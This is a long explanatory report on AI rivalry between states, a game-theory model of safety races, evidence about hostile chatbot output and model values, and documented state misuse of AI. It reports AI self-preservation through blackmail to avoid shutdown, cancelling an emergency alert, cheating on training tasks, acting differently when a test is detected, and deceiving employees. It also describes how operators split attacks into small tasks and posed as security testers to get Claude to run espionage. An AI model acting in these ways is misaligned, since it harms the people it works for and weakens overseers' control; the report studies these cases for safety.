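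The bureau named China's military modernisation as the threat. It said China could use advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make faster and more accurate military decisions, and to improve autonomous military systems. It also cited surveillance and other human rights abuses. These are all things people would do with working systems, and the bureau did not give loss of control as a reason.

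Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the change in thinking at a conference held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. The United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

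### What calling AI a security threat permits

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this kind of change "securitisation" in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with the standing to speak, such as a minister, declares that something valuable, usually the state, faces a threat to its existence. The speaker claims that the threat justifies emergency measures outside the normal rules of politics, and an audience accepts the claim. Without that acceptance, the speaker has only made a "securitising move". The threat may be real or imagined, because the theory is about what the declaration allows a government to do.

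Putin's remark barely counts as a securitising move, since he asked for no exceptional measures. The State Council invoked national security, but much of what it ordered was the planning, subsidy and training that Beijing uses for other industries. NSCAI made a clear securitising move. It said this was no time for "incremental toggles" to research budgets, and that facing AI-equipped adversaries without AI was "an invitation to disaster". But it could only make recommendations, and many were ordinary policy measures, such as fellowships and easier visas for skilled workers.

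The chip controls are the strongest case. The bureau brought them into force in stages over two weeks and invited public comments afterwards. It also claimed authority over some chips made abroad with American technology. But it stretched the normal rules more than it broke them, because it was acting under an export control law that Congress passed in 2018.

Between 2017 and 2022, China and the United States used emergency language mainly about each other. What a government says is under threat affects which exceptional measures it considers. A government that fears losing its lead will want more chips, more skilled people, more secrecy and faster deployment. One that feared a machine nobody could correct could use the same language to justify compulsory inspections of laboratories or a halt to training.

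### How a race lowers safety

A contest between states can make loss of control over AI more likely even if no government wants that outcome. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this could happen. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow the team down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

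A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team also takes on an extra risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so every team settles on *s* = µ/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

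For the other two cases, let *x* be the capability of the winning team, *k* be *en* − *e* + 1, and Δ be the gap between the two most capable teams. Safety is at most 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), or 0 if µ ≥ *en* |
| Only their own | *x*/*k* | 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)*k*) if µ < *k*, otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) |
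| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ < *e*, otherwise that plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) |

In an example with two bitter rivals (*e* = 1 and µ = 2), team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. If neither team knows these capabilities, both choose full safety under the formula. A wins by 0.5 to 0.2, and there is no risk of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A still wins, but with a 25% chance of disaster.

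If both capabilities are public, A knows that B could abandon safety altogether and score 1.2. To be sure of matching that, A has to cut its safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If A were any more careful, B could win while keeping a little safety. B would take even that slim chance of success because it considers a victory for A worthless. A was the better team throughout, and only the teams' knowledge changed.

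These figures are for one pair of capabilities. The next table averages over all the capabilities the teams might have and changes one factor at a time.

| Case | Nobody's capability known | Own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Capability matters more (µ = 4) | 0% | 8% | 23% |

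Whenever there is any danger, less enmity reduces it. Adding teams usually increases it, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Ignorance is the safest condition in the model, which raises doubts about NSCAI's advice that US intelligence agencies prioritize collecting scientific and technical information. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low.

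The model is highly simplified. It has one decisive prize, whereas in reality several companies may reach a similar level within months of each other. In the model, every team judges the risk correctly, no team can sign an agreement, and a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. During the race, safety slows a team down and never helps it build a better system. In a LessWrong discussion titled *AI arms race*, one reader objected that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Nobody has measured *e* or µ for real governments, so the percentages show how the incentives work and are not forecasts.

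The model also caps enmity (*e*) at 1, so it leaves out anyone who would rather have a disaster than see a rival win. Below that limit, it connects the two threats, because a government that fears what a hostile state would do with powerful AI has a high *e* and therefore accepts a greater risk of disaster from its own system.

### Whether talk of a race makes one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race is risky even if nobody is racing, because it can crowd out careful discussion of how to develop AI well and encourage countries to see each other as enemies. They warned that a real race would give teams a reason to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and that winning could give one group dangerous power over others. They urged researchers to challenge the language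 of a race and present AI as something countries could develop together for the common good.

Others reply that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. China's State Council set its target of leading the world in AI by 2030 before Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. If China will pursue that target anyway, they argue, American officials who avoid the word "race" only slow their own country's response. A version of this argument became common in 2025 as a case against slowing AI development. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had partly accepted its premise, writing that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, including China's goals. People still disagree about whether the language makes the rivalry worse.

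There is some reason to think it can. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. Politicians had demanded more missiles to close a gap that did not exist, although the rivalry itself was real. In the race model, a leader who wrongly believes that a rival is close behind gives up safety for nothing. The AI documents also drew on each other, as the State Council cited other countries' strategies and NSCAI then cited China's. But that could have happened without any talk of a race, because governments also watch each other's spending.

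The same uncertainty affects the case for chip controls. In the model, when all capabilities are known, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. A lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 give a safety of 0.6. Controls that doubled the lead would let the leader be completely safe if enmity stayed the same. If they also doubled enmity, its safety would still be 0.6.

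## What chatbots have said about humanity and what tests of their values show, 2023 to early 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could ask a machine what it thought of humanity. Some chatbot output resembled the moral route to human extinction, in which a machine concludes that the planet would be better off without people. The most cited cases are the ChaosGPT experiment of 2023, a reply from Google's Gemini chatbot in 2024 and a post on the agent forum Moltbook in 2026. Each case's value as evidence depends on who set the goal and who wrote the text.

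### Three hostile texts and Musk's warning

On 5 April 2023 a Twitter account called ChaosGPT described human beings as "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence". The post, reproduced in Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*, said the account was committed to eliminating them before they caused the planet more harm. The account ran on AutoGPT, a program that takes a broad goal from a user, has a language model break it into steps and then carries them out. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, a user had instructed it to "destroy humanity". The program warned the user to continue at their own risk, and the user typed "y". The user's list of goals, which news reports reprinted, already called humanity a threat to the planet's well-being.

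Even within the run, saving the planet was a means of persuasion. The Decoder quotes a plan in which the model proposed to claim that humanity must die for the planet's sake, because the claim would stir people's emotions and win them over to its violent plans. The agent then ran a few searches and picked out the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear weapon. The most harmful thing it did was tweet about the bomb. A person chose the goal and a model wrote the words, so this was human misuse of a tool far too weak to achieve that goal.

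On 13 November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini chatbot for homework about the problems of ageing adults when it sent him a threatening message, apparently unprompted. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* prints the message, which called him "a burden on society", "a drain on the earth" and "a stain on the universe", and ended by asking him to die. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* notes that it seemed unrelated to the earlier questions. Google, quoted in *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024), said that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that it was acting to prevent similar ones.

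That explanation doesn't identify a cause, and the message was a failure of a product that millions of people used. But the message contains no argument about humanity's effect on nature. It addresses one person, "you and only you", and "drain on the earth" is one of a string of insults.

Matt Schlicht, the chief executive of Octane AI, launched Moltbook in January 2026 as a discussion site where AI agents post and people mostly watch. An agent called "Evil" posted "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE". The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* quotes the post as declaring that humans are "made of rot and greed". According to nextpit, it set out a four-step plan for "total human extinction" and gave the destruction of the environment as one of the reasons. It is unclear whether a person wrote the post, requested it, or only gave an agent a villain's name and let it continue in character.

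Each of these was easy to do. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was unprotected, which let people post as any agent, and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Fortune (2026) reported on a researcher who traced the three most viral screenshots of agents planning to talk in private. Two led to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, told Fortune (2026) a few days later that the site probably mixed human writing, AI writing and AI writing on topics chosen by a human. He added that autonomous agents were nevertheless real and improving quickly.

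On Joe Rogan's podcast on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI safety summit opened, Elon Musk described some environmentalists as "extinctionists" who see humanity as a plague on the Earth. The Independent's *Elon Musk* reports that he named Les Knight, founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. The Star (2023) quotes Musk as saying that if such people programmed an AI, "its utility function will be the extinction of humanity". A utility function is a formula that scores how good each outcome is, and a system that maximises it seeks the outcome with the highest score.

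Taken literally, Musk's warning is about misuse, because the system would be doing what its programmers wanted. Knight's movement asks people to stop having children and doesn't call for killing anyone, and the companies that train frontier models have strong commercial reasons to keep such an objective out. A subtler and more plausible version of Musk's worry is that a model might pick up the attitude that humans are bad from its training text or its trainers' judgements, without anyone intending it. Researchers can look for that attitude, but screenshots of a chatbot's replies aren't enough to establish it.

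### Why a hostile sentence is weak evidence of a goal

A language model continues whatever text it is given, so a chatbot can write a villain's speech on request and a defence of humanity a minute later. A single reply can't reveal whether a system has a goal, because a goal shows only in how the system's behaviour adapts as circumstances change.

Hostile replies can also arise by chance, because chatbot software usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers. If a chatbot gave a billion replies a day and one in a hundred million was hostile, it would give ten hostile replies a day. A screenshot of one could reach millions of people who never see the other replies.

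Hostile text can still cause harm when a model is running as an agent. The software around ChaosGPT turned the model's words into searches and posts, and a stronger model with better tools could have done more with the same instruction. But the text cannot establish that the model would have had a hostile aim without the user. Better evidence would be an attitude that recurs across many differently worded questions, affects what the model does, and appears without anyone asking for it.

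### Measuring preferences with forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for recurring attitudes in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt gave a model two of these, labelled A and B, and told it to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They asked each question repeatedly, and swapped the order of the options because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

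They then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the scaled gap between the two averages into a probability, using the normal or bell curve. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%.

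As an invented example, let *x* be "a flood spares a village of 100 people", with μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.6, and let *y* be "a flood spares a rare wetland", with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.8. The averages differ by 0.8, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is 1, so the formula gives Φ(0.8), or about 79%. If asked 20 times, the model should choose the village about 16 times. If its answers were noisier, with both spreads doubled, the probability would fall to Φ(0.4), or about 66%. If the averages were swapped and the original spreads kept, the model would rank nature above people and choose the village only about 21% of the time.

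Researchers use a computer to find the values of μ and σ that best reproduce the observed percentages, and then to predict choices that were not used to find those values. If the predictions are good, one ranking explains most of the model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the predictions were better for larger models. The largest models also had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sets of three that the researchers sampled.

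The finding that drew most attention was about human lives. The researchers asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *N* is the number of lives, and *a* and *b* are values that the computer fits. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, ln, each additional life adds less utility than the one before. Two curves give an exchange rate, the number of lives from one country that have the same utility for the model as one life from another. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. Because ln(10) is about 2.3, ten American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues found roughly this rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also found a rate of about ten Christian lives to one atheist life, and a higher utility for GPT-4o's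 own well-being than for that of a middle-class American.

If a system with power over people acted on such rates, the consequences would be terrible. But a preference for Japanese lives over American ones has nothing to do with protecting the planet. The researchers also scored outcomes by how much coercive power they would give an AI. Larger models generally gave lower ratings to outcomes that would give an AI more of this power, with some exceptions, which counts against a takeover. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences. That resembles Bostrom's point that an agent has reason to keep its goals unchanged, but the researchers said it didn't mean that existing models actively resisted correction.

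### How much the wording matters

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether surface details of the questions had produced their rankings. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and placed the questions inside long software logs. The rankings stayed much the same, but every version required the model to choose one of the options.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o would still rank the same countries if it could express no preference. On a four-point scale that forced it to choose, a ranking of nationalities appeared again. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair of countries, so they all had the same score of 0.50.

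The headline claim that GPT-4o values a Japanese life ten times as highly as an American one therefore holds only when the model has no way to call them equal. Its neutral answers don't prove that it is unbiased, because a developer can train a model to give the polite answer to a sensitive question. A hospital that asked an agent to allocate scarce beds also might not offer it a neutral option.

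Forcing a model to choose also doesn't by itself turn pure indifference into a ranking. When two options were close, GPT-4o often answered "A" in either order, and averaging over both orders turns that habit into a 50–50 split. The ranking therefore required some tilt towards certain nationalities, though it doesn't show how much that tilt matters. Rewording the original prompt made GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions much weaker. Mazeika himself said in an online discussion that letting models reason before they answered brought the exchange rates much closer to one for one.

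The job that a developer gives a model can also change its answers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries shifted with the context of its deployment. Mazeika and colleagues, however, found stable answers when they surrounded their questions with software logs, perhaps because a role or purpose alters a ranking and irrelevant text does not. *Randomness, Not Representation* also found that models judged cover letters differently when the prompt cast them as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Values that change with a model's assigned role are unlikely to be lasting aims.

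### People against animals and the environment

The planet scenario requires a model to rank nature above human lives, which comparisons between nationalities can't test. Mazeika and colleagues list animal species among the things they could compare and mention a goat as a possible unit, but they discuss exchange rates only between groups of people or between people and AIs.

Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, found that when models had to choose whom to save, they favoured one human over several animals more often than human participants did. But on attitude questionnaires, the same models expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than people do.

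Earlier evidence is consistent with this. Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models the dilemmas of the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid a crash. The models broadly shared people's preference for sparing humans over animals. Small changes in wording also shift answers to these dilemmas, so the results are better evidence of a general preference than of an exact rate.

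Jotautaitė and colleagues also found that the models seemed to give more weight to mental capacity than to species. When an animal and a human had equal capacities, the models showed no preference for either, and when the prompt described the animal as more capable, they tended to save the animal. A model following that rule would tend to favor an AI more capable than any person over people. The finding is tentative, but it resembles GPT-4o's high rating of AI well-being, and it is closer to a reason for putting machines above people than for putting the Earth above them.

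Saving animals is also only a partial test of environmental values. Callicott's land ethic, for example, supports sacrificing a deer for a forest. Economists' methods come closer to testing such values. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models established choice tasks and scores the options on both payoffs and environmental effects. Its statistical model allows for lapses, so a random answer doesn't count as a value. Such a method can estimate how much money a model would give up for a cleaner environment. That doesn't show how many lives it would give up, since many people who would pay to save a wetland would never kill for it.

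### Whether the rankings affect what models do

A coherent ranking would be more worrying if a model worked to bring about the outcomes it ranked highest. Mazeika and colleagues reported a first sign of this. They asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. But this test recorded only what the models said, not whether they would act on it.

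Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether AI models' preferences could motivate their work. They measured how seven models ranked religions, nationalities, animal species and policies. For the first three, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved. The fitted rankings predicted on average 94% of the choices held back from the fitting, so these models had coherent preferences in the same sense as the models Mazeika studied.

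The models then wrote essays, grant summaries and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome that the model had ranked near the top, and the other named one from near the bottom. A panel of three other language models compared the two pieces without seeing the outcomes attached to them. If a model's preferences affected its work, it should have written better for the outcomes it preferred.

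Over 8,400 comparisons, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, which is no better than chance. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a preferred outcome | Promises a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
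| Urges the model to do its best | No such plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A plain request for effort improved the models' writing, but promising to save their favourite animals did not. This is good evidence against treating a forced-choice ranking as a list of things a model wants. It is more limited evidence about danger, because preferences can influence behaviour in ways other than writing quality. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals to help, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

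The drop for harmful outcomes is a reason not to dismiss model values altogether. The researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and the work was still worse after outright refusals were removed. So at least one kind of value, an aversion to harm, did affect performance. If developers can train a model to have that aversion, they or anyone else with access to its parameters could presumably train it to have worse values.

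### Hostility from unrelated training

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for code with code that contains security holes, without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about humanity, AI or morality. The researchers then asked the altered model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what it thought about humans and AIs.

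On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to users who were bored or wanted quick money. Betley and colleagues called the effect "emergent misalignment" because narrow training had produced broad, unintended hostility.

A control experiment suggested why. The researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a computer security class. Models trained on that version did not become hostile. Since the code was identical, the hostility came from what the original examples implied about the assistant. An assistant that secretly sabotages users is malicious, and a model that learns to write as that character will presumably sound malicious on other subjects too.

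This comes closer to the subtler version of Musk's worry than any of the viral screenshots, since a model trained to write insecure code also produced answers showing contempt for people. But its best-known hostile answers were about domination by AI and showed no concern for nature. The rate of hostile answers also depends heavily on the questions, and was much lower on a broader set. OpenAI researchers reported in June 2025 that training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its normal behaviour.

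Anthropic found a similar effect in training closer to what it uses for its products. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude, the company's model, not to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in environments where cheating worked. Claude cheated and went on to other destructive behaviour. Amodei thinks it had concluded that it was a "bad person". The wider misbehaviour went away when the researchers changed the instructions to invite cheating, on the grounds that it would help them understand the environments. This fits his explanation, since cheating no longer implied bad character.

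### Blackmail in a fictional company

All the hostility so far was in words or programming exercises. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments in which models could act against a person who stood in their way. The experiments tested 16 models from several companies, including Anthropic's competitors.

In the main scenario, a model runs as an email agent at a fictional American company, with instructions to advance the country's industrial competitiveness. It learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. The agent can send emails without approval. Nobody tells it to protect itself or to use what it knows.

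Many models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and any conflict between the agent's goal and the company's, the blackmail almost disappeared. Instructions not to endanger people or exploit their private affairs reduced the blackmail but did not stop it.

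Models often wrote out their reasoning before acting, citing the coming shutdown and their assigned goal as motives. Some noted that blackmail was unethical and went ahead. None of this involves a judgement about humanity. The behaviour closely resembles that of Russell's coffee robot, with a compromising email in place of the button that disables the human, so it supports the instrumental route to harm. Written reasoning doesn't always accurately explain an action, but the control runs support it here, because the behaviour stopped when the pressures the models described were removed.

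Anthropic also built a more extreme scenario, in which the executive is trapped in a server room with too little oxygen and the agent can cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Anthropic called the scenario extremely contrived and said it then knew of no case of agentic misalignment in real use.

Critics thought the approach was too contrived to support claims about what models want. The scenarios gave the model a secret, a deadline, an easy means of blackmail and few other options. A model trained on fiction may simply continue the story the way fiction usually does. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared such research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and ran too few controls. They asked for clearer hypotheses and less talk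 of what models "want" or "believe".

Amodei defends the artificial set-up on the grounds that ordinary training may contain similar traps by accident, and developers might recognise them only afterwards. The cheating experiment supports his argument because it used real training environments. His reply is a reason to think such behaviour possible, but not to treat the percentages as forecasts. A 96% rate of blackmail in one invented company can't be used to estimate how often an agent would blackmail someone in a real one. Better evidence on that came in mid-2026, when companies' agents acted outside their instructions on real networks.

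In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes remarked in its reasoning on whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. One would expect the opposite if models had only been playing along with an obvious story. But the model reached these conclusions itself rather than being assigned them by the researchers, so the runs may have differed in other ways.

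The same problem affects results on newer models. Anthropic reported large improvements with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. Yet Amodei says the model could detect that it was being tested during some of the company's safety tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal state so that it treated the situation as real, its behaviour got worse. A low score can therefore mean that a model has become safer, that it behaves well when it detects a test, or both.

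### Stories about hostile AI as training data

If a model blackmails an executive because the scene resembles a story, the stories in its training text may be part of the danger. Amodei suggests that a model could learn how an AI is supposed to behave from the many science fiction stories in which AIs rebel. He also thinks a model might take moral ideas it has read to extremes and decide that exterminating humanity is justified because people eat animals or have driven species to extinction.

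This is the closest the head of a major AI company has come to describing an AI that turns on humans for the planet's sake. He offers it as one example of how training could go wrong unexpectedly. He gives it no probability and cites no experiment in which a model reached that conclusion. He also rejects the argument from first principles that catastrophe is inevitable or even probable. In his view, models pick up many humanlike characters from their training text and later training selects among them, which makes a model that single-mindedly pursues one goal less likely and strange personalities more likely.

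Researchers have begun to test whether text about AI changes how AI behaves. In January 2025, Anthropic researchers reported training models on invented documents that described Claude as a system that cheats to get higher scores but gave no examples to copy. These models became more likely to cheat, while documents saying that Claude does not cheat had no such effect. Further training of the kind developers use for finished products removed the most serious behaviour. Amodei mentions a related experiment in which Claude, after receiving training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, deceived the company's employees and undermined their instructions.

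Cameron Tice and colleagues went further in January 2026 by training models from scratch, varying how much of the training text discussed AI behaving badly or well. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Models trained on more text about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions more often. Adding text about well-behaved AI had a larger effect in the other direction, cutting the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

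These results suggest that writing about AI catastrophe slightly increases the risk it describes, although nobody has shown this effect in a frontier model. Keeping such writing out of the training data might make a model easier to manage, but it would give the model less information about the failures it may be asked to help prevent. Adding accounts of AIs that behave well avoids this drawback, and it had the largest effect in the January 2026 experiment.

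## Recorded use of AI by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, February 2024 to late 2026

Hostile governments have used AI in real operations, whereas the blackmail experiments took place in invented companies. Most of what the public knows about these operations comes from AI companies, which investigate their own users, close accounts and choose what to publish. Outsiders can check some of the companies' claims but rarely see the logs.

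### Five groups in February 2024

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed the accounts of five state-linked groups, meaning hacking or propaganda groups that investigators tie to a government. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gives most of the technical detail, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) lists what each group wanted from the models.

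| State | Group | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| China | Charcoal Typhoon | Researching companies and security tools, fixing code, writing text probably meant for phishing |
| China | Salmon Typhoon | Translating technical papers, looking up intelligence agencies, fixing code |
| Russia | Forest Blizzard | Research on satellite communications and radar, simple scripts |
| Iran | Crimson Sandstorm | Phishing emails, help with code, ways to avoid detection |
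| North Korea | Emerald Sleet | Finding experts on North Korea, drafting text probably meant for phishing, understanding published software flaws |

The names are Microsoft's. Phishing means sending messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files.

A search engine, a translation program or a programming forum could have handled most of these requests. Microsoft compared some of Salmon Typhoon's questions to web searches, and said the model had refused to help that group with code that looked malicious. Neither company had found a significant attack that used the models. OpenAI added that earlier tests with outside security experts had found that GPT-4 gave attackers little that public tools without AI did not. Both companies sell these models and had an interest in playing down the danger. But the list of requests supports their conclusion, and AI companies have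 since published much more alarming reports about their own products.

### How a company ties an account to a government

In the 2024 cases, Microsoft started from groups it already knew. It was tracking more than 300 of them, including 160 that worked for states, by their servers, accounts and other traces. It passed details of their activity to OpenAI, which looked for matching accounts. Older investigations had identified the government behind each group. In 2018, for example, American prosecutors publicly described hacking by Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence, which Microsoft ties to Forest Blizzard.

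Other investigations start from what a user types. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026, covering cases from December 2025 to August 2026) describes Iranian propagandists who hid their location with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks but repeatedly told the chatbot where they worked. Anthropic compared their statements with public information about them. In another case, a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries, led the company to an account in the Central African Republic.

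Sometimes the choice of targets is the main clue to who is behind an operation. One group of accounts used Claude to compile Chinese-language files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist organisations, Falun Gong and the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, with notes on how to put pressure on each person. It is hard to think of a customer for these files other than the Chinese state. But targets are much better evidence of whose interests an operation serves than of who pays for it. In a related case, Anthropic had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an officer.

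Skill used to be another clue that a government was involved, because few others could afford large teams of good hackers. Anthropic now considers it unreliable because criminals and a lone political activist have run campaigns much like a spy agency's. In one of the company's own cases, Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, used Claude to hunt for unknown flaws in security products and to collect material on foreign governments and armed forces. Two of them were undergraduates. Anthropic calls this an espionage operation, and the collection matched the interests of the Chinese state. But Anthropic also says that the group concentrated its hands-on hacking on victims inside China, an odd priority for a foreign intelligence service, and it doesn't tie the group to any agency.

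### What the companies cannot see

Each AI company can see only how its own service is used. OpenAI can't read what a Russian officer types into Google's Gemini, and no company sees the prompts when a government runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Google acknowledges that it has no direct means of stopping hostile groups from developing their own AI tools. Investigators of propaganda can see the text a model writes, but they need other evidence to find out who read it.

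Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers to train their own models. Anthropic could therefore read requests from people who had chosen a Chinese model. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to judge whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Another worked with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry. Anthropic competes with both developers, so it has an interest in publicising their conduct. If its account is right, state employees were already using AI where American companies would not normally see them. American companies probably don't see most Chinese state use of AI.

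The number of accounts a company closes is a poor measure of harm. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that total depends on how many accounts each offender opened and how hard the company looked. One man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to mass-produce fake news, and Anthropic found no evidence that it reached a wider audience. A consultant in Mali used a single account to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The finished platform ran on a local model, so closing his account didn't shut it down. Hackers also steal customers' access to AI services, which makes the innocent customer appear to be the attacker.

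A ban therefore establishes that somebody tried something. Whether the attempt succeeded, and whether AI made the difference, needs separate evidence.

### The Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic detected the most widely discussed case, which it labelled GTG-1002, in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a tool that lets the Claude model write and run programs, against roughly 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, including some at major technology companies and government agencies.

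People chose the targets. The group's software then split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude, so that each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude surveyed a target's systems, looked for a way in and reported what it found. A person read the results and decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted stolen data by intelligence value, and a person approved what to take.

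In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work across the campaign. It inferred this from the number, speed and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second.

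That percentage covers only the tactical work, not building the software or using the stolen information afterwards. It also doesn't mean that the attacks were 80–90% more successful. If people still did a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same staff could run at most five to ten times as many operations, assuming the quality held up.

Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, so they lost some of the time it had saved them. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

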